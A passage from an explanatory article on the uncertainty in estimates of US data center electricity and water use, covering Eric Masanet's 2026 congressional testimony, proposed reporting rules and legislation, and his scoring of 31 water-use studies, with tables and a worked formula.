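This and the plateau of the 2010s are evidence against the claim that efficiency inevitably raises energy use, but neither rules out a partial effect. Koomey and Masanet write that AI researchers often used efficiency gains to train bigger models, which raised electricity use, and they want scenarios to allow for such rebounds. The size of the rebound remains an open question.

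Because so much is uncertain, they prefer a set of scenarios to a single forecast, and they want some of the scenarios to depart sharply from conventional wisdom. Masanet has cited nine projections of US data center electricity use in 2030, collected by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), that range from 235 TWh to more than 1,000 TWh. The lowest would mean modest growth from 2023 and the highest nearly six times the 2023 level, so a utility cannot sensibly plan for the average of the two.

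### The House hearing

On February 24, 2026, Masanet took this argument to the House Science Committee's Subcommittee on Investigations and Oversight. The Bren School account of the testimony describes four blind spots:

1. Most operators do not publish the energy and water use of individual data centers. Apple discloses electricity for each site, Meta discloses electricity and water withdrawals, and Google discloses water withdrawals and consumption. Others give totals for a region or the whole company, or nothing.
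2. The figures that do come out are old. They usually appear in annual reports about the previous year, while new sites have different cooling, different server racks and sometimes their own power plants.
3. Operators, utilities and local governments sign nondisclosure agreements about new projects. A town may have to approve a data center without being able to check how much power and water it will need.
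4. Nobody knows whether the uses of AI save more energy and water than they cost. Masanet cited an independent analysis that found inadequate evidence for many corporate claims of environmental benefits.

Masanet based his recommendations on things governments and companies already do. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) and the Census Bureau have long collected data from other large energy users and published it in anonymous form. Many US operators already report data on their individual European sites under the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive. The cement industry runs its own program, Getting the Numbers Right, which publishes data while protecting trade secrets. Masanet wanted an American equivalent for data centers, along with agreed standards for measuring how much energy AI applications use or save. He also argued that open data could encourage innovation, since outside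 researchers could use it to build better models and find promising technologies.

The European example is probably the strongest of these, because it weakens the objection that reporting is impractical. The cement program is a weaker precedent for a town that wants to know about one building, because protecting trade secrets usually means combining the figures from many sites.

The other two witnesses talked mainly about supply and who should pay for it. Marsden Hanna of Google said the company pays for all the electricity its data centers use and for the extra grid equipment they need, according to Roll Call's *Trump touts push to contain AI energy costs* (2026). Paige Lambermont of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which favors free markets and limited government, blamed policy for the scarcity of power. *Written Statement of Paige Lambermont* (2026) calls for faster permits and for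 private utilities, separate from the grid, that could serve data centers directly.

Republicans on the panel largely agreed with those two, while Democrats wanted more data on how data centers affect communities. But the disagreement was partly about what to do first. Lambermont cited an Energy Department projection that demand would grow by 35 to 108 gigawatts by 2030. The top of that range is about three times the bottom, so anyone deciding how many power plants to permit soon faces the problem Masanet has worked on, which is how to measure the energy use of data centers.

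### New rules on reporting

Four months later, on June 25, 2026, the committee approved H.R. 9372, the Data Infrastructure Energy Measurement and Standards Act, by 34 votes to 1 (Davidson, 2026, *House committee advances data center study bill*). Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat whose Virginia district has more than 300 data centers, sponsored it with Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Valerie Foushee, a Democrat. The bill then went to the House floor. In July, *Data Center Energy Measurement and Standards Act*, from AIP's FYI, still listed the committee vote as the last action. Subramanyam did not mention Masanet when announcing the vote.

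The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9372* (2026) would allow, but not require, the National Institute of Standards and Technology to research better ways to measure energy and water use, including for AI training and inference. The institute could also study gaps in the data and researchers' access to it. The bill would not require operators to report anything. Common definitions would make later reports easier to compare, but they would not produce any data by themselves.

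The EIA has moved closer to what Masanet asked for. In March 2026 it began voluntary pilot surveys in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC. It then told Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley that it planned a mandatory survey, according to the Office of Sen. Warren (2026). On November 27 it proposed an annual survey of every US data center designed for at least one megawatt of computing equipment. The EIA expects about 1,400 responses a year at a total cost of $1.16 million, or about $830 each. Voltgrid News reported that the proposal does not specify whether answering will be compulsory. The EIA is accepting public comments until January 26, 2027.

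A compulsory survey would give national modelers most of the data they lack, but it would do less to fill the other gaps. The EIA would publish only combined figures, so a town negotiating over a particular site would learn little from them. Each survey would also cover the previous year rather than the current one.

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a law on energy permits and grid costs that President Trump signed on December 3, 2026, may provide another source of data (EconoTimes, *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs*, 2026). The version that passed the Senate would make utilities report their electricity sales to data centers separately (Edwards, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, 2026). Sales figures would help check the models, although they would miss electricity that data centers generate for themselves.

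### Inflated forecasts or a shortage of power

People who agree that the data are poor still disagree about whether forecasts are more likely to be too high or too low. Koomey and the nonprofit GridLab argued in 2026 that forecasts of data center demand are inflated. In January PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and much of the mid-Atlantic, cut its near-term demand forecast. Forecasts may run high because a developer can ask several utilities to supply the same project, and nondisclosure agreements make the duplicates hard to spot. Forecasts from the 2000s and 2010s also overshot by a wide margin, which supports the view that current ones are too high.

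The consultancy McKinsey sees a shortage of power as the more immediate risk, and Lambermont's testimony supports that view. Lambermont noted that 104 gigawatts of dependable generating capacity are due to retire by 2030, just as demand is rising again for the first time in nearly two decades. Power plants take years to build, so a utility that waits for certainty may build too late. And the forecasts that overshot demand came mostly from years when the move to the cloud was still saving electricity.

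Both readings can be right, because forecasts for 2030 may be too high for the country while a few places run short of power now. Whether it is worse to overestimate or underestimate demand depends on who bears the cost. Other customers may have to pay for unused power plants, while a shortage delays new data centers and can raise prices for everyone on the grid.

Masanet partly agrees with both positions. He told the Bren School that the surge would not continue indefinitely, because "some business models will collapse" and AI data centers will not always run at full capacity. But he also said the strain on the grid was real, and pointed to Northern Virginia, where utilities have kept fossil fuel plants open to meet data center demand. He expects AI's energy use to keep growing even with better efficiency. He and Koomey have advised caution about all long-range projections, including the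 modest ones.

Masanet was not claiming that the forecasts are inflated, and he has not given his own figure for 2030. He has been more definite about how to reduce the impact. In the Massachusetts talk, he called for smaller models built for specific problems, strict efficiency standards, sites with plenty of renewable power and little water stress, and the reuse of waste heat. He also wanted storage and flexible demand to ease the load on utilities, and as much disclosure from operators as possible.

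## The 2026 review of data center water estimates

Estimates of data centers' water use are based on their electricity use, which is itself uncertain, and converting electricity to water adds more uncertainty. In *The water use of data center workloads* (2025), Nuoa Lei, Jun Lu, Arman Shehabi and Masanet calculated that the water needed for a computing task can vary more than 10,000-fold. Servers differ about tenfold in efficiency. The water consumed per kilowatt-hour of server electricity varies over 1,000-fold, depending on factors such as the power grid, the cooling system and the climate.

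Masanet's *Estimating data center water use* (2026) examines how well researchers handle this variation. He wrote the paper alone and posted it on October 3. He set out 14 best practices and scored 31 earlier studies against them, much as he and Koomey had criticized energy estimates in "Does not compute". All 31 studies made original estimates for a city or a larger area, and 13 had come out since January.

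### Where the water goes

"Water use" can mean at least four things. Withdrawal is the amount a utility or company takes from a river, lake or aquifer. Some of that leaks from the pipes, and the amount that reaches the data center is the input. Discharge is what the data center sends back out, often to a treatment plant. Consumption is the input minus the discharge, and most of it is water that has evaporated. A typical data center consumes 74 percent of the water it withdraws, according to the Pacific Institute's *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?*

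Most of the water goes to cooling. Air or liquid carries heat away from the servers, a second loop often passes the heat through a chiller, and a third loop releases it outdoors. In many data centers the third loop ends in a cooling tower, where evaporating water removes the heat. Evaporation leaves minerals behind, so operators regularly drain some of the water and replace it.

A "closed-loop" system recirculates the same liquid, but a data center that has one can still use water after the first filling. The term may describe only one of the three loops, so a data center may cool its chips with a sealed liquid loop and still release the heat through an open cooling tower. Even when the outdoor loop is closed, some cooling towers spray water over the sealed pipes, and some "dry" coolers spray water to cool the incoming air. The air in the server room may also need humidifying.

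The first filling takes little water. Masanet estimates that a data center with 100 megawatts of computing equipment needs roughly 0.5 to 1.5 million liters for it, about what three to eight American homes use indoors in a year. None of the 31 studies counted this water.

Dry coolers that spray no water consume almost none on site, but dry cooling has usually needed more electricity, which also takes water to generate. Many power plants evaporate water to cool their steam, and water evaporates from hydroelectric reservoirs. Gianluca Guidi and Francesca Dominici of Harvard treat cooling water and power-generation water as two separate problems, according to *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026), from Harvard's Salata Institute. A town can meter the water a data center uses for cooling, but the water used to generate its electricity may come from another river basin.

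### The formula and its inputs

Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the number of liters used at the data center per kilowatt-hour of IT electricity. The energy water intensity factor (EWIF) is the number of liters used to generate each kilowatt-hour the data center draws. In simple form, the calculation is:

Water = IT electricity × WUE + IT electricity × PUE × EWIF

The first term is the water used on site, and the second is the water used to generate electricity. PUE appears in the second term because generating the overhead electricity takes water too. In the full version, Masanet applies the formula separately to each region, period and type of data center.

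The formula shows when saving water on site increases total water use. If dry cooling saves 1 liter per kilowatt-hour of IT electricity but raises PUE from 1.2 to 1.4, each kilowatt-hour of computing needs another 0.2 kilowatt-hours from the grid, so total water use rises wherever the EWIF is above 5 liters per kilowatt-hour. Newer AI servers may largely avoid this tradeoff because some can run on cooling liquid at 45°C or more, which outdoor air in many places can cool without a chiller.

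The values used in a water estimate have to be consistent with each other. One standard version of WUE counts only the water entering a data center, and another subtracts some of the water that leaves for reuse. An analyst who uses the first version to estimate consumption will overestimate it if the data center discharges much water. None of the 31 studies stated which version it used.

Ten studies used liters per kilowatt-hour of the data center's total electricity, a measure similar to WUE, which is based on IT electricity only. At a PUE of 1.5, 2 liters per kilowatt-hour of total electricity equals 3 liters per kilowatt-hour of IT electricity, so confusing the two gives an error of a third or more.

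Operators' own figures are just as mixed. Amazon Web Services funded a 2026 white paper, *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, which Koomey announced on his website. It covers the 20 largest operators, seven of which publish no WUE. Of the other 13, some report withdrawals, some report consumption, and some do not specify which.

### How two estimates can differ 24-fold

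To show how much these choices matter, Masanet calculated US water consumption in 2030 once with the lowest inputs he found in studies of the United States and once with the highest. The two electricity figures come from scenarios by the Electric Power Research Institute and span a narrower range than all published projections do.

| United States, 2030 | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| IT electricity (TWh) | 295 | 612 |
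| WUE (liters per kWh) | 0.22 | 2.5 |
| PUE | 1.04 | 1.75 |
| EWIF (liters per kWh) | 1.11 | 7.6 |
| Water on site (trillion liters) | 0.07 | 1.53 |
| Water for electricity (trillion liters) | 0.34 | 8.14 |
| Total (trillion liters) | 0.41 | 9.67 |

In the low case, 295 TWh at 0.22 liters per kilowatt-hour comes to about 65 billion liters of water on site, which Masanet gives as 66 billion. The high case is more than 20 times as much. For electricity, the low case is 295 × 1.04 × 1.11 and the high case is 612 × 1.75 × 7.6, which is about 24 times as much.

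The electricity projections account for only a factor of two of the difference. The rest comes from the water needed per kilowatt-hour of computing, which is about 1.4 liters in the low case and 15.8 in the high case. WUE varies the most of any input, but the EWIF affects the total more because 84 percent of the water in both cases goes to generating electricity. Using the low WUE in the high case would cut the total by 14 percent, while using the low EWIF would cut it by 72 percent.

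Neither case is a forecast. The low WUE and PUE come from a 2025 study of AI servers by Xiao and colleagues, who assumed a large shift to advanced liquid cooling. The example applies these values to all data centers. The high WUE, PUE and EWIF come from Jha and colleagues (2025), who drew on Berkeley Lab's 2016 report. That report's EWIF is based on power plant data from 1995 to 2000.

Other estimates suggest that both on-site figures are extreme. The Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) puts current on-site consumption in the United States at 17 to 19 billion gallons (64 to 72 billion liters) a year. It cites projections of 60 to 110 billion gallons (about 230 to 420 billion liters) by 2030. The low case would mean almost no growth from today, and the high case is nearly four times the top of the projected range.

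The low figure for electricity is also hard to compare with present estimates. The Water Foundation cites an analysis estimating that generating power for data centers consumed 211 billion gallons of water in 2023, or about 800 billion liters. That is more than twice the low case for 2030, even though electricity use is growing, partly because the low EWIF, from Guidi and Dominici, leaves out hydropower.

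### Why hydropower changes the answer

Water evaporates from the reservoirs behind dams, but analysts disagree about how much of that loss to attribute to electricity. They can count all the evaporation (the gross method) or subtract what the land and river would have lost without the dam (the net method). They must also decide how to divide the loss when a reservoir serves irrigation, flood control and recreation as well as power.

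Suppose a reservoir loses 100 liters of water for every kilowatt-hour its dam generates. If the valley would have lost 60 liters without the reservoir, the net loss is 40. If the reservoir has four uses and the analyst divides the net loss equally among them, electricity's share is 10 liters. These two adjustments reduce the factor to a tenth of its size without any change in the dam or the weather.

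Real figures vary even more. Masanet uses US data from a 2016 study by Emily Grubert. Counting all of a reservoir's evaporation and attributing it all to electricity gives 84 liters per kilowatt-hour. Counting only net evaporation and dividing it equally among the reservoir's uses gives 4.32, about a twentieth as much. On a grid that gets 6 percent of its power from dams, roughly the US share, the choice of method changes the average EWIF by almost 5 liters per kilowatt-hour. Hydropower accounting could therefore explain most of the gap between the EWIFs of 1.11 and 7.6 in Masanet's example.

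Withdrawals can produce still larger differences. Reig and colleagues (2020) count the water that passes through a dam's turbines as withdrawn, even though it may flow downstream for others to use. As a result, the withdrawal factor for hydropower can be more than 1,000 times the consumption factor for the same region.

### How the 31 studies scored

Masanet scored each study from 1 (weak or no adherence) to 3 (strong adherence) on the 14 practices, and split some of the practices by input. He also wrote each practice as a question that a journalist or official could ask about a published number.

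| Purpose | What analysts should do | What Masanet found |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity (3 practices) | State which kinds of water the study covers, define them and keep to those terms | 68% stated their scope explicitly, but only 29% kept to precise terms |
| Diligence (4) | Show and defend the inputs, explain the hydropower accounting and quantify uncertainty | 48% gave ranges or scenarios; 57% of those using WUE did not justify their values |
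| Quality (4) | Use data that fit the place, period and technology; make the work replicable; break down the results; get peer review | 39% were easy to replicate; 80% of WUE values fit poorly or were impossible to check |
| Shared knowledge (2) | Discuss limitations and suggest specific further work | 23% discussed limitations meaningfully; 16% gave useful suggestions |
| Communication (1) | Compare like with like | 7 of the 18 studies that made comparisons did so fairly |

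The studies scored highest on stating their scope, averaging 2.5, and lowest on hydropower, averaging 1.2. Of the studies that estimated the water used to generate electricity, 85 percent did not explain how they handled reservoir evaporation. Masanet saw no general improvement over time.

Poorly fitting data were the next most serious weakness. Many studies applied old factors to future years, or held WUE and PUE constant while the industry changed. Hyperscale sites grew from about 20 percent of data center capacity in 2018 to 48 percent in 2025, according to the Pacific Institute (2026), so an average from the last decade reflects a mix with fewer hyperscale sites.

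It is easy to unfairly compare water consumed with water withdrawn. An average American home takes in 522 liters a day for indoor use, but much of that goes down the drain for treatment. Dividing a data center's daily consumption by 522 therefore understates how many homes consume the same amount. In the Massachusetts talk, Masanet equated 300 billion liters of data center consumption with about one day of US crop irrigation. By his later standard, that comparison is fair only if the irrigation figure also counts water consumed rather than withdrawn.

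Masanet judged 39 percent of the studies easy to replicate and another 29 percent replicable with effort. The total is about two-thirds, although he gives it as "roughly four-fifths" in the text.

### How far to trust the scores

Masanet devised the rubric and applied it himself. He published it with a reason for every score, so readers can dispute individual judgments. But he reports no second scorer, so it is unclear how often another expert would have agreed. Experts could more easily disagree about whether a study offers a "clear, scientific justification" than about whether it states its PUE.

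He was also judging some of his own work, since Berkeley Lab's 2016 and 2024 reports are among the 31 studies. If every score counts equally, a method Masanet does not use, the 2024 report ranks third, behind two studies by other groups, and the 2016 report ranks around twentieth. These rankings show no obvious sign of favoritism.

His influence on the field's data is harder to discount. Masanet traced the sources of the on-site water figures in the 27 studies that estimated direct water use. Ten relied on simulations derived from a model that he and Lei built in 2020. Another ten relied on two estimates from 2016, one of them in the Berkeley Lab report. Only three used recent figures that operators had reported or advertised, and four did not disclose a source. As with the electricity estimates, agreement among these studies is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

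The scores mostly measure how well researchers chose and documented their inputs, not how close they came to the true amount. Without measurements from more data centers, nobody can check the accuracy of most of the estimates.

An accurate national total would not show whether a particular town will run short of water. Since 2022, two-thirds of new data center construction has been in areas already under high water stress, according to the Water Foundation. Demand for cooling water usually peaks in the hottest hours, when the local supply may already be strained. About 40 percent of the 31 studies analyzed water stress or scarcity, but only one, by Han and colleagues (2026), estimated how much water supply capacity data centers need at peak demand. Masanet wants researchers to add such local measures and agree on a common standard for hydropower.
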